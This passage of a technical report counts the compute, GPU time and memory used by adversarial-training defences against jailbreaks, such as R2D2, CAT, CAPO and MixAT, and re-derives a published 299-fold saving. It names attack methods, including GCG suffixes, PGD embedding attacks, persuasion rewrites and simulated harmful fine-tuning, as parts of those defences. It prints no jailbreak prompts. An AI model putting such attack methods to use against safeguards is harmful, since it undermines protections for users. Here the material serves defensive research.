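Here $a$ is the average number of attempts, including discarded ones, per kept prompt. The attacker has $N_A$ parameters, processes $T_c$ tokens of instructions and generates a prompt of $T_p$ tokens. The target has $N$ parameters and generates a response of $T_r$ tokens. The judge has $N_J$ parameters, processes $T_j$ tokens and generates a verdict of $T_v$ tokens. If the defence also trains the attacker, that training takes $C_A$ of compute, spread over the $E$ prompts the program keeps. The formula assumes each model stores its activations for earlier tokens while it generates, so it processes every token once.

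In an example where the attacker, target and judge models have eight billion parameters each, the attacker processes 500 input tokens and generates 200, the target generates 300, and the judge processes 600 and generates 50. One attempt then takes 29.6 trillion FLOPs. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each kept prompt takes 296 trillion FLOPs to produce. A full fine-tuning update on that prompt and a 50-token refusal, 250 tokens in total, takes 12 trillion. For the same 250 tokens, ten PGD steps would require 80 trillion FLOPs and five GCG steps about 10,300 trillion.

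A judge with 70 billion parameters would account for over 80% of the compute used in each attempt, even though it writes only 50 tokens. The attacker's training can matter just as much. If it took five million trillion FLOPs and the attacker produced 10,000 useful prompts, it would add 500 trillion FLOPs to each prompt, more than all ten attempts with the smaller judge.

*From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (Li and Song, 2027) reports the running time of MACE, a defence that trains an attacker and a defender against each other in rounds. For each harmful request, a tree search tries sequences of rewriting tactics, such as role-play followed by a false premise. The attacker writes each version, the defender answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scores the result. MACE then trains both models with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For models of about seven billion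 parameters, a round takes about 1.5 hours on eight H800 GPUs, so the default run of four rounds takes 48 GPU-hours.

That figure covers the search and the training of both models. It can't include GPT-4's computation, which runs on other hardware. The search evaluates up to 50 versions of each of the 1,332 requests in the training data, so GPT-4 may have to score as many as 66,600 versions per round, or about 266,000 over four rounds. GPT-4 also scores the new responses that the models generate during reinforcement learning. No one can convert these calls into FLOPs without knowing GPT-4's size, but a report could still give the number of calls and tokens.

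The limit of 50 doesn't fix the compute used on the local GPUs either. Li and Song point out that it applies to evaluated versions, not forward passes, and that the search makes extra model calls to decide which tactic to try and to sample several outputs for the same input. They also note that, although their comparison of attacks allows every method 50 attempts, one attempt can involve more model calls in some methods than in others.

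The average attack success rate was 8.8% against the trained defender and 11.9% against the best existing defence Li and Song tested. Their measure averages two rates, one from a search for refusal phrases and one from a model's judgement of harm. Both of the compute-intensive parts seem to contribute. Keeping the attacker fixed raised the attack success rate by 12.8%, and replacing the tree search with random rewrites raised it by 20.7%. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, so half the GPU-hours might have given most of the benefit. Li and Song leave comparisons at equal compute to future work, so we can't tell how well the other defences would do with the same 48 GPU-hours.

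An attacker model uses much less compute without a search or a judge. Tamber and colleagues also tried training on paraphrases, with one of Google's Gemma 3 models writing one for each text. In the formula, $a$ is 1, and the terms for the judge and the attacker's training disappear. The paraphrasing model can still use a lot of compute if it is large, and the one used for the models that grade chatbot answers had 27 billion parameters. Paraphrases did little for robustness, so the researchers left them out of their combined training method. They also saved compute in that method by choosing one text attack at random for each text instead of running them all.

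### Mixing text and embedding attacks

*MixAT* also uses one-off rewrites, made by an outside model that rephrases a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. It then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text with a ten-step PGD attack. By default, half of the attacked batches use rewritten requests and half use the originals. The calls to the outside model cost less than a dollar per run.

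The paper gives these training cost estimates for several defences on Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot model. The GPU-hours are calculated from its figures by multiplication. PAP-AT trains on the rewritten requests without PGD.

| Defence | GPUs | Training time | Training steps | GPU-hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 8 A100 | 16 h | 2,000 | 128 | $192.0 |
| CAT | 2 A100 | 6 h 40 min | 760 | 13.3 | $20.0 |
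| PAP-AT | 2 A100 | 2 h 50 min | 300 | 5.7 | $8.9 |
| MixAT | 2 A100 | 4 h | 300 | 8.0 | $11.2 |
| LAT | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 min | 100 | 1.7 | $8.3 |
| MixAT | 1 H200 | 2 h 5 min | 300 | 2.1 | $10.6 |
| MixAT with GCG | 1 H200 | 16 h | 300 | 16.0 | $80.2 |

On A100s, MixAT uses 40% fewer GPU-hours than CAT, entirely because it trains for 300 steps instead of 760. Each MixAT step takes longer, at 48 seconds compared with about 32 for CAT on the same number of GPUs. Both run ten PGD steps, so the extra time probably comes from the rewritten requests, which are much longer than the originals. PAP-AT takes 34 seconds per step with no inner loop, which also suggests that text length matters.

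At the same speed per step, CAT would need about 5.3 GPU-hours for 300 steps, 2.7 fewer than MixAT, but it would protect the model less well. *MixAT* measures robustness by the share of harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeds. That share was 75% for CAT on the shorter schedule and 15% for MixAT. The rewritten requests therefore seem well worth the extra compute.

Adding GCG increased training time much more. The researchers put GCG suffixes in 10% of the attacked examples and ran the attack for only 100 steps, but training time still rose from about two hours to 16 on Zephyr-7B, a factor of 7.7, and by a factor of 8.1 on a 14-billion-parameter model. (The paper's text gives the increase as five times in one place and eight in another.) If one training example in eight is a harmful request, as in CAT, the run contains only about 240 GCG attacks. They took almost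 14 hours, or roughly two seconds per GCG step, which is close to the 2.4 seconds estimated above from the timing in *HarmBench*.

With GCG included, the share of requests for which some attack succeeded fell from 15% to 7.5% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 15% on Llama-3-8B. The test used 40 requests, so these drops are three and four requests. The researchers judged that including GCG took too much extra compute for practical use. A developer mainly worried about GCG might decide differently, since GCG's own success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 22.5% to 2.5%.

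### Attacks prepared in advance

A defence can avoid the inner loop by training on a fixed set of attacks. *HarmBench* describes a 2023 experiment of this kind by Neel Jain and colleagues, who considered existing attacks too compute-intensive to run during fine-tuning. Other defences fall between these two approaches. Suyu Ge and colleagues, whose work *HarmBench* also describes, generated new attacks four times during training, and Howe and colleagues also trained in rounds.

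Fixed attacks go out of date as the model learns. When *MixAT* generated all its attacks against the original model instead of the current one, the share of requests for which some attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. (An appendix gives slightly different figures.) Fixed attacks used less compute but produced a much less robust model, so a comparison between the two methods has to include robustness as well as compute.

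The compute used to generate a fixed dataset should count towards a defence if the next user would have to generate the dataset again. If the attacks target one particular model, applying the defence to another model requires a new set, so the defence compute should include the search even when a different team ran it. Generating 1,000 GCG suffixes at 20 minutes each takes 333 A100-hours, compared with eight for the MixAT run on A100s.

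A developer can download a public collection of prompts that work on many models for free, like other training data, so the compute used to make it shouldn't count towards that developer's defence compute. The report should still name the collection, its size and the method that produced it. If a laboratory makes a dataset for ten of its own models, it can count a tenth of the compute towards each, provided that it states both the total and the number of models.

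Evidence on transfer suggests that GCG suffixes often need regenerating. In *MixAT*, suffixes made for Llama-3-8B succeeded against that model 47.5% of the time, while suffixes made for Zephyr-7B succeeded against it 25% of the time, no better than asking for the harmful text directly. Training on suffixes made for another model may therefore save the compute spent on search but lose much of the benefit.

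This rule also matters when one method generates its own attacks and another downloads them. The second will appear to use less compute, partly because someone else has already run the search that produced its attacks. Reporting total compute both with and without the compute used to create the dataset lets readers see how much of the difference comes from the method.

### Attacks that change the weights

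In defences against harmful fine-tuning, such as TAR by Tamirisa and colleagues, each attack step is a training step and takes about $6NT$ operations. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, adds only a few operations per weight. After $K$ steps, the defence measures how much harm the attacked model would do, or how well it still refuses, and uses the result to update the original weights.

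An exact calculation of that update is expensive. The attacked weights depend on the original ones through every step of the simulated fine-tuning, so the gradient has to go back through all $K$ steps, including the gradients that the attacker computed. A training step has about three multiplications for each weight matrix, and going back through it takes two for each of these, six in all, or about $12NT$. With $6NT$ for the final loss, the total for one model update is

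$$6KNT + 12KNT + 6NT = (18K+6)\,NT.$$

First-order approximations leave out the middle term. They compute the gradient of the final loss at the attacked weights and apply it directly to the original weights, which reduces the total to $(6K+6)NT$. For 50 attack steps, this is $306NT$ instead of $906NT$. Because the approximation ignores how changing the original weights would alter the attacker's path, it may point the update in a worse direction, especially when the simulated attack moves the weights a long way.

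The memory saved can matter more than the operations saved. Backpropagating through the attack requires the weights from every step, which must be either stored or recomputed. For an eight-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, each copy takes 16 GB, so storing 50 copies takes 800 GB, not counting activations. A first-order method needs only the original and the attacked copy, or 32 GB.

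Adam, a common optimiser, also needs memory for two running averages per weight, which take 64 GB for this model at four bytes per number. The simulated attacker and the defence each need their own set, so the total is 128 GB. A simpler optimiser in the inner loop would save up to half of that, but a real attacker might well use Adam. Simulating an attacker who trains only an adapter saves memory and reduces the compute per step to about $4NT$, but then the defence never trains against an attacker who changes every weight.

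Compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, the first-order method has an overhead ratio of $(6K+6)/6 = K+1$, the same as the old rule of thumb for PGD. This assumes that the attacker and the defender process equally many tokens per step. They needn't, because one simulated attack produces a single set of attacked weights, which the defence can test on as many examples as it likes. PGD, by contrast, has to find a separate perturbation for each example. If the attacker's batches contain $T_a$ tokens and the defender's $T_d$, the ratio becomes

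$$1 + K\,\frac{T_a}{T_d}.$$

With 50 attack steps and equal batches, the defence takes 51 times as much compute as ordinary training. If the defender's batches are four times as large as the attacker's, the ratio falls to 13.5, although the simulated attack takes as much compute as before.

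## A published 299-fold saving, counted again

Xhonneux and colleagues report that CAT and CAPO, which attack embeddings, need at least 299 times less compute than R2D2, which attacks text. They derive the figure in an appendix by counting forward and backward passes over each whole training run, so anyone can redo the calculation with different inputs.

### The count for R2D2

The appendix treats every pass as equal, whatever its direction or length. Suppose a run makes $M$ model updates, each on $b_u$ utility examples and $b_a$ attacked examples, with $K$ attack steps per attacked example and $B$ candidate suffixes per GCG step. The total for R2D2 is then

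$$M\,\big[\,2(b_u + 2b_a) + b_a K (B+2)\,\big].$$

The first term covers training. A utility example needs one forward and one backward pass, while an attacked example needs two of each because the loss includes terms for both the refusal and the harmful text. The second term covers the attack, in which each GCG step takes $B+1$ forward passes and one backward pass.

Xhonneux and colleagues use 2,000 updates, each with 224 utility examples and 32 attacked examples. Each attack runs 5 GCG steps with 512 candidate suffixes per step. One update therefore takes 576 passes for training and 82,240 for the attacks, a total of 82,816, and 2,000 updates take 165,632,000. Testing candidate suffixes accounts for 98.9% of these passes.

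In their main text, they say R2D2 refreshes its attacks only once every few updates, which would lower the total. But their formula includes five GCG steps at every update, which matches the description in *HarmBench*.

### The counts for CAT and CAPO

A PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, so for the embedding attacks the factor $B+2$ becomes 2:

$$M\,\big[\,2(b_u + 2b_a) + 2b_a K\,\big].$$

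Both methods take ten attack steps and use batches of 64. CAT attacks one example in eight, while CAPO has no utility data and attacks all 64. The table splits the published totals into their parts (the split is arithmetic):

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Attacked examples per update | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Utility examples per update | 224 | 54 | 0 |
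| Passes for attacks | 164,480,000 | 124,800 | 460,800 |
| Passes for training on attacked examples | 256,000 | 24,960 | 92,160 |
| Passes for training on utility data | 896,000 | 84,240 | 0 |
| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |

The figure of 54 utility examples for CAT looks like a mistake. A batch of 64 with seven utility examples for each harmful one contains 56 utility examples and 8 harmful ones. Using 56 raises CAT's total by 1.3%, to 237,120.

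The total also doesn't apply to all five models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained with CAT. They trained four of them for five epochs, but Llama 2 for only two. At the same number of updates per epoch, the Llama 2 run would have taken 312 updates and 93,600 passes.

CAPO's total leaves out the forward passes of the reference model, a frozen copy of the original model, because the formula has no term for them. The loss compares the model being trained with this copy, which has to score the refusal and the harmful text for each example. Running the reference model at every update would add 46,080 forward passes, or 8.3%. But the reference model is given only the unattacked request, so its scores never change. A program could compute them in the first of CAPO's 20 epochs and store them, which would add only about 2,300 passes.

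### Several ratios from one comparison

R2D2's total is 299.5 times CAPO's. It is 708 times CAT's, or 699 times with the corrected batch. Xhonneux and colleagues' claim of "at least 299 times" therefore comes from CAPO, the smaller of the two savings. If CAPO ran the reference model at every update, its ratio would fall to 276.

The paper's ratio of 128.5 for a single attacked example compares a complete PGD attack, which starts from scratch, with only the five GCG steps that R2D2 spends improving a suffix from its pool. A full 500-step GCG attack takes 257,000 passes, 12,850 times as many as the PGD attack. The 128.5 ratio is lower because R2D2 reuses suffixes from its pool, which greatly reduces the compute it needs for each attack.

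The whole-run ratios exceed 128.5 because they also depend on how long each method trains and on how many examples. If R2D2 kept its schedule but replaced its five GCG steps with ten PGD steps, the run would take 2,432,000 passes, 68 times fewer than with GCG. CAT takes another 10.4 times fewer passes because it makes fewer updates on smaller batches. Its 708-fold reduction is the product of these two factors, and only the factor of 68 comes from attacking embeddings instead of text. CAPO's 299-fold reduction splits in the same way into 68 and 4.4.

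Even the 68-fold saving depends on the data mixture. If the program attacked every example, as CAPO does, swapping GCG for PGD would give a 107-fold saving. Utility data reduces the saving because it requires the same number of passes with either attack.

R2D2 uses 896,000 passes on utility data alone, nearly four times CAT's total. Even if generating GCG suffixes had required no passes, CAT would still have used fewer passes than R2D2 in this comparison, because it trained for less time on fewer examples.

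Xhonneux and colleagues also report that an R2D2 update took 1,567.8 seconds, 490 times as long as an update with an embedding attack. The difference in passes is smaller. One R2D2 update takes 276 times as many passes as a CAT update and 54 times as many as a CAPO update. The 490-fold difference isn't a second estimate of the 299-fold saving, because it compares single updates and doesn't account for R2D2 making more of them.

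### Two descriptions of R2D2

The R2D2 total is based on 2,000 updates with 32 attacked cases each. *HarmBench* describes a run of 500 updates with eight cases each. Both numbers are a quarter as large, and since almost all the passes are used for attacks, using them reduces the total by a factor of nearly sixteen.

With the same batch of 256, eight attacked cases leave 248 utility examples. One update then takes 528 passes for training and 20,560 for attacks, so 500 updates take 10,544,000 passes. The ratio falls to 19 for CAPO and 45 for CAT. The batch size affects the total very little, because removing all the utility data would lower it by only 2.4%.

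The next table shows all four combinations of the two disputed numbers. The last column gives the time for the GCG steps alone, at the 2.4 seconds per step estimated earlier from *HarmBench*. Everything in it is arithmetic:

| Updates | Attacked cases per update | Total passes | Ratio to CAPO | Ratio to CAT | A100-hours for GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32 | 165,632,000 | 299.5 | 708 | 213 |
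| 2,000 | 8 | 42,176,000 | 76 | 180 | 53 |
| 500 | 32 | 41,408,000 | 75 | 177 | 53 |
| 500 | 8 | 10,544,000 | 19 | 45 | 13 |

Running times don't show which row is right. *HarmBench* reports 128 A100-hours for its run on eight GPUs, which is much more than the bottom row needs and much less than the top row needs, even before adding the time for model updates. If each of the eight GPUs attacked its own eight cases, GCG would need about 107 A100-hours. That fits better, but this setup is a guess, because *HarmBench* says only that eight test cases are updated per iteration.

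At the 1,567.8 seconds per update reported by Xhonneux and colleagues, 2,000 updates would take 871 hours on a single A100, 6.8 times the 128 A100-hours in *HarmBench*. If the *HarmBench* figure covers only 500 updates, each one took about 922 A100-seconds. The two timings then differ by a factor of 1.7, and the rest of the gap comes from the number of updates. If it covers 2,000, each update took about 230 A100-seconds and the timings differ by a factor of 6.8. Different software or a different number of cases per update could explain the difference in timings in either case.

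The Center for AI Safety uploaded the model's weights to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as *zephyr_7b_r2d2* on 26 February 2024. The model card, where developers usually describe the training, is empty. A copy of HarmBench's main README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the release of the training code to the same day, 20 days after the benchmark first came out. It gives no settings for the training run. The copy comes from a version of the code that FAR AI, a research non-profit, made "for getting R2D2 working".

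Xhonneux and colleagues cite another README, in the adversarial-training folder of HarmBench's code, for the batch size of 256, so the code's settings may have differed from the paper's by the time they counted. Their split of 224 utility examples to 32 attacked ones is the same seven-to-one mixture that CAT uses, and they may have carried that proportion over to R2D2. *MixAT* also lists 2,000 updates, but the number may come from Xhonneux and colleagues, in which case it would not independently confirm theirs.

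None of this shows that either team made a mistake. R2D2 has two documented sets of settings, and nobody has established which one produced the released weights. A reader who quotes a ratio should quote the settings with it.

The choice also affects later papers. Sheshadri and colleagues report a 700-fold saving in passes. If they took R2D2's total from Xhonneux and colleagues along with the counting method, using the settings in *HarmBench* would reduce that saving to about 45-fold.

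### What a pass count hides

In the 299-fold figure, a pass through a model with two billion parameters counts the same as a pass through one with seven billion, even though the runs being compared used models of different sizes. The R2D2 run used a model with seven billion parameters. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the compute for larger models, so they ran CAPO only on Gemma, with two billion, and Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion. (One of their results tables has a row for CAPO on Zephyr-7B, but they attribute that result to CAT in the text.) Measured in operations at equal text length, the gap between the actual runs would be about 550-fold for Phi-3-Mini and 1,050-fold for Gemma, using these rounded sizes.

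That extra saving comes from using a smaller model, so it is irrelevant to a developer choosing a method for one particular model. The ratio of 708 for CAT doesn't include it, because CAT ran on Zephyr-7B, which has the same architecture as the R2D2 model. CAT is therefore the better-matched comparison, but Xhonneux and colleagues left it out of their headline.

Text length can raise or lower the ratio. CAT truncates its training texts at 256 tokens and CAPO at 128. Counted in passes, CAPO needs 2.4 times as much compute as CAT, but if every text reached its limit, CAPO would process only 1.2 times as many tokens. In practice, most harmful requests are short, and CAT's longer texts are probably its utility conversations.

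R2D2's compute depends mainly on how many tokens each candidate test processes. If the program stores the activations for the shared request and reprocesses only 40 of every 100 tokens in each test, R2D2's total falls from 165.6 million passes to the equivalent of 67.3 million, and its ratio to CAPO's total falls from 299 to 122. A count of whole passes is the same with or without stored activations.

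The methods also train different sets of weights. Xhonneux and colleagues froze the model's weights, compressed them to four bits each, and trained adapters on top. Their Zephyr release contains only the adapter weights. The R2D2 release contains all 7.24 billion weights in a 16-bit format, which suggests full fine-tuning but doesn't prove it, because developers can merge an adapter into the model before releasing it.

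This difference barely changes the ratio, even though an adapter roughly halves the operations in a training backward pass. If every pass is weighted by its operations, at equal model size and text length, the ratio is 301 for CAPO and 710 for CAT. Training passes make up less than 1% of R2D2's total, so doubling the operations in their backward half has little effect. The four-bit weights don't reduce the number of operations. They save memory and may therefore remove the need for a second GPU, but a pass count doesn't measure these savings.

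The two methods also started from different models. R2D2 started from the base version of Mistral 7B, which hadn't been trained to hold a conversation, so R2D2's utility data had to teach the model to chat as well as keep it useful. CAT started from models that other developers had already trained to follow instructions, and the count doesn't include that earlier training. Giving both methods the same starting point might let R2D2 use fewer utility examples, but those examples account for only 0.5% of its passes, or 2.4% with the settings in *HarmBench*.

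### The smallest defensible ratio

We can also choose the assumptions least favourable to embedding attacks. We use R2D2's settings from *HarmBench* and assume that its program reprocesses only 40 of every 100 tokens when it tests a suffix, and that CAPO runs its reference model at every update. R2D2 then needs the equivalent of 4.4 million passes, and CAPO needs 599,040. At equal model size and text length, R2D2 still uses seven times as much compute as CAPO and 19 times as much as CAT, with CAT's batch corrected to 64.

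GPU time gives a similar answer by a different route, since the A100-hours in *MixAT* put R2D2 at 9.6 times CAT.

These embedding-attack defences therefore need much less compute than R2D2 under every count here, including those that combine several assumptions in R2D2's favour. The factor of 299 holds only for CAPO, when compute is counted in passes and R2D2 is taken to run 2,000 updates with 32 attacked cases each. The best estimates of the saving from replacing GCG with PGD and changing nothing else are 68-fold with those settings and 31-fold with the settings in *HarmBench*.

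## Operations, GPU time and memory as measures of cost

R2D2 needs 708 times as much compute as CAT by the pass count of Xhonneux and colleagues, but 9.6 times as much by the A100-hours in *MixAT*. Doubts about R2D2's settings explain some of the gap, but the two figures would differ even if everyone agreed on the settings, because passes and GPU-hours measure different things.

### What each unit counts

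Pass counts are easy to check against published settings, but they don't reflect model size or text length. FLOPs account for both, as well as the kind of pass, and don't depend on the hardware. However, they measure only arithmetic, not the time a GPU spends moving data, waiting or running inefficient code.

Seconds per update include all of that, but each measurement applies only to one machine and one batch size. GPU-hours multiply the elapsed time of a whole run by the number of GPUs. In the *MixAT* timings, R2D2 took 2.4 times as long as CAT on four times as many GPUs, so it used 9.6 times as many GPU-hours.

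The monetary cost of a run also depends on the hourly price of the GPU. Moving the default MixAT run from A100s to an H200 cut its GPU-hours by nearly three-quarters but its estimated cost by only about 5%, because an hour on the H200 cost over three times as much as an hour on an A100.

Energy use depends on how much power the GPUs draw and how long they run. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) found that FLOPs correlated with energy use when models searched code for security vulnerabilities, but not when they searched for duplicated code. The paper recommends running time as a more accurate proxy for energy use. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) criticises an earlier FLOP-based energy estimate for relying on theoretical efficiency figures instead of measured power.

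Peak memory is the most memory a run occupies at any moment. It doesn't add up over a run as operations and GPU time do, but it determines whether the run fits on a particular GPU.

Researchers often report one or two of these units and assume that the rest would agree. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that the ranking of models can reverse from one unit to another, so authors can unintentionally misrepresent a method's efficiency. They also found that most units agree when the models compared belong to one family. In one image model they measured, cutting the input from 785 tokens to 50 reduced both FLOPs and time about 18-fold. A further cut to 17 tokens reduced FLOPs 4.8-fold but time only 3.5-fold. FLOPs are therefore a fair guide to time when two runs differ only in the amount of work and that amount is large in both.

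### Hardware utilisation

Manufacturers publish a peak speed for each GPU, in operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak which a run achieves, and it links FLOPs to GPU-hours:

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{\text{FLOPs}}{3600\; u\, P}$$

where $u$ is the utilisation and $P$ is the peak speed of one GPU. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of conversion, and cites a utilisation of 38–43% for the training of Llama 3.1 on H100s.

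Full fine-tuning of an eight-billion-parameter model with ten attack steps takes 188.4 trillion FLOPs per 512-token example, or about 1.9 million trillion for 10,000 examples. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOPs per second, so the run takes 1.3 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation and 5.3 at 10%. Small fine-tuning runs with custom attack code may well fall short of the 40% utilisation that a large laboratory reaches in its main training run.

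Some researchers estimate FLOPs by multiplying the utilisation in a training log by peak speed and time. This can severely undercount the operations in adversarial training, because many tools assume that each token takes $6N$ operations, as in ordinary training. With ten attack steps the true figure is $46N$, so a run at 40% utilisation would appear in the log as 5.2%, and the estimate would leave out 87% of the operations. *Planner-R1* (2025), which trains models with reinforcement learning, estimates FLOPs in this way and states that its total covers only the model updates. It excludes generating text and running the reference model because the training software doesn't report utilisation for either. A similar total for a defence like MACE would omit most of the search.

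Tools also differ in what they count as time. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of computing infrastructure for language models, defines utilisation as observed speed divided by the peak speed of all the chips. For Google's TPU chips, however, it counts only the time the chips spent running operations with recorded FLOPs, so idle gaps between those operations don't lower the result.

### Operations needed and operations performed

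A GPU often performs more operations than the algorithm requires. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes model FLOPs, the operations one forward and backward pass requires regardless of implementation, from hardware FLOPs, the operations the chips perform.

The two differ most when a program recomputes activations. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. The program can instead store a few and recalculate the rest when the backward pass needs them. In tests by Korthikanti and colleagues, full recomputation cut activation memory by about 90%. It also added a second forward pass, which should make a training step a third longer. For one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, the combined time for the forward and backward passes rose by 39%, from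 19.6 to 27.2 milliseconds. Recomputing only the parts of attention that use a lot of memory but little arithmetic increased the time by 7%.

Utilisation can hide this extra work. On 2,240 A100s, a 530-billion-parameter model reached 54.2% utilisation with the team's improved method and 42.1% with full recomputation, both measured in model FLOPs, which exclude recomputed operations. Including those operations would raise the second figure to about 56%, by this report's calculation. The chips would then appear about equally busy under both methods, even though a quarter of the operations under full recomputation repeated earlier work.

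Recomputation increases the operation count of an attack step proportionally more than that of a model update. The additional forward pass raises a model update from $6NT$ to $8NT$ and an attack step from $4NT$ to $6NT$. With ten attack steps, the total rises from $46NT$ to $68NT$, an increase of 48%. The program may be able to avoid most of this increase by recomputing only during the model update. Computing the input gradient through a weight matrix requires the weights but not the stored activations, so the attack steps need less memory than the update and might fit without recomputation. Turning recomputation on for the whole model would lose this saving.

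Padding also adds operations. GPUs process batches of equal-length texts, so programs often fill short texts with blank tokens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes changing the training software so that these tokens skip the expert layers of a mixture-of-experts model. In adversarial training, a batch might combine 50-token harmful requests with 250-token conversations. If a program pads the requests to 250 tokens, then at every attack step it performs five times as many operations on them as their length requires.

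### Why equal operations take unequal time

A GPU must read a weight from memory before it can multiply by it. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second but read only about two trillion bytes. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in two operations per token, so a pass over $n$ tokens performs about $n$ operations for each byte it reads. The arithmetic takes longer than the reading only above roughly 156 tokens. Below that, the pass is memory-bound, and shortening the text hardly makes it faster.

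Each PGD step in the inner loop builds on the last, so a program can't run the steps in parallel. Attacking a single 40-token request would leave most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity unused, but the program can attack several requests at once. Eight requests of 40 tokens would give each pass 320 tokens.

GCG's candidate suffixes don't depend on one another, so a program with enough memory can test all 512 in one batch. At 40 tokens each, the batch contains 20,480 tokens, which easily fills the GPU. The program can also divide the candidates among several GPUs, which shortens the wait without reducing GPU-hours. A GCG pass therefore tends to take less time than a PGD pass over the same number of tokens, which probably explains part of the difference between the 700-fold saving in passes and the 36-fold saving in GPU-hours that Sheshadri and colleagues reported. Once the GPU is full, though,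 doubling the number of candidates takes about twice as long.

Dehghani and colleagues found the same effect inside models. They compared a 48-layer image model with one that had fewer, wider layers and similar FLOPs and parameter counts. The deeper model looked better on both measures, but it had no clear advantage when compared by running time, because more of its operations had to wait for earlier ones.

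Generating text is the extreme case, because a model can score a given text in one pass over all its tokens but has to write new text one token at a time, with a full pass for each. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) reports that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, reached 47% utilisation when reading prompts and 30% when generating answers, with 256 texts in a batch. Without batching, utilisation can be hundreds of times lower. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports that an audio model called Bagpiper generated 53 tokens per second on an H100 with a simple program and 5,695 with one that batches requests. Utilisation rose from 0.096% to 9.95%.

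These differences affect defences that use an attacker model. In the earlier example with three eight-billion-parameter models, each attempt generates 550 tokens and each kept prompt takes ten attempts, so generation alone uses 88 trillion FLOPs per kept prompt. An H100 would take either 0.9 seconds or 93 seconds to do this, depending on which of Bagpiper's two utilisation levels it ran at.

Four-bit weights, which CAT uses, take a quarter of the memory of 16-bit weights but do not reduce the number of operations. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for modelling machine-learning infrastructure, rejects the assumption that they always bring a proportional speed-up. They do not make a run faster when arithmetic limits its speed, as it usually does in training. They help more with memory-bound work such as generating text.

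Adapters can increase running time. A GPU runs each operation as a small program called a kernel, and starting a kernel takes a fixed time no matter how little work it does. An adapter adds several small kernels to each layer. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed three models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on an A100. The forward and backward passes together took between 11% and 47% longer with an adapter than with full fine-tuning, at every model size and text length tested. Based on the operation count, an adapter should have cut the time of a training step by a third. Ko attributes the slowdown to the GPU running the adapter's kernels one after another, and expects an adapter to save time only in much larger models.

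The forward pass slowed down the most. In the largest model, it took 58% longer at 512 tokens, and an inner loop with ten attack steps would repeat that delay ten times. Since the weights don't change during the attack, a program could merge the adapter into the main weights beforehand and separate it again for the update, although four-bit weights would make this harder.

Inefficient code can outweigh all these effects. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes an algorithm that did relatively worse on running time than on FLOPs, largely because a small fraction of its operations ran in slow Python code and took most of the time. New attacks often start out as similarly inefficient research code.

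No simple correction converts FLOPs into running time, so anyone who needs a running time has to measure it. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (Barba Roque and Cruz, 2026) took a formula that an earlier study had proposed for this conversion in image networks and tested it on a newer GPU. The tests confirmed that layers with equal FLOPs take different times to run. But the times also jumped and oscillated as layers grew, and the formula generally underestimated them.

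### Time and memory measured together

He and colleagues measured time and memory for their own method, LAT-ReFT, which trains one small module and runs its attack on a pruned copy of the model. They compared it with LAT and CAT on H200 GPUs, with eight attack steps and inputs of up to 512 tokens:

| Model | Method | Seconds per step | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | CAT | 0.791 | 25.3 |
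| Pythia-1.4B | LAT | 0.652 | 25.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | LAT-ReFT | 0.444 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | CAT | 0.861 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LAT | 0.647 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LAT-ReFT | 0.565 | 14.8 |

On Pythia-1.4B, LAT-ReFT used 31.5% fewer estimated FLOPs than LAT and took 31.8% less time. On Qwen2.5-3B, it used 41% fewer estimated FLOPs but took only 12.7% less time. He et al. attribute the smaller time saving to fixed overhead and implementation details, such as launching and synchronising kernels and moving data in memory.

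Their figures fit this explanation. By their estimates, a LAT-ReFT step required about 157 trillion FLOPs on either Pythia or Qwen, but it took 27% longer on Qwen. Qwen has 36 layers and Pythia has 24, so the GPU had to run more kernels in sequence. Each kernel also processed fewer tokens, because a step used four examples on Qwen and eight on Pythia.

With eight attack steps, the formulas in He and colleagues' appendix imply that CAT needs about 5% fewer operations than LAT, but CAT took 21% longer on Pythia and 33% longer on Qwen. CAT's adapter may be responsible, as in Ko's tests. However, He and colleagues timed the part of each program that was marked in its code as the training computation, so some of the difference could come from where the timing started and stopped in each program.

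Peak memory followed a different pattern from operations and GPU time. LAT-ReFT's peak was 56.6% below LAT's on Pythia and 73.8% below it on Qwen, where the time saving was smallest. Full fine-tuning has to store a gradient and Adam's two running averages for every weight. For Qwen's three billion parameters, these take a calculated 19 to 31 GB, depending on the number format. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from stored activations, because on Qwen LAT-ReFT both attacks and trains at layer 18 and needs no gradients below it. CAT trains under 1% of the parameters but used nearly as much memory as LAT, so training few parameters doesn't guarantee low memory use.

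The memory saving might also allow a larger time saving than the table shows. LAT-ReFT uses 14.8 GB, which leaves most of an H200's memory empty, and a developer could fill the space with larger batches to spread the fixed time over more examples. He and colleagues used the same batch size for all methods, so the comparison is fair per step but doesn't show how fast each method could run on a full GPU.

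### Which unit answers which question

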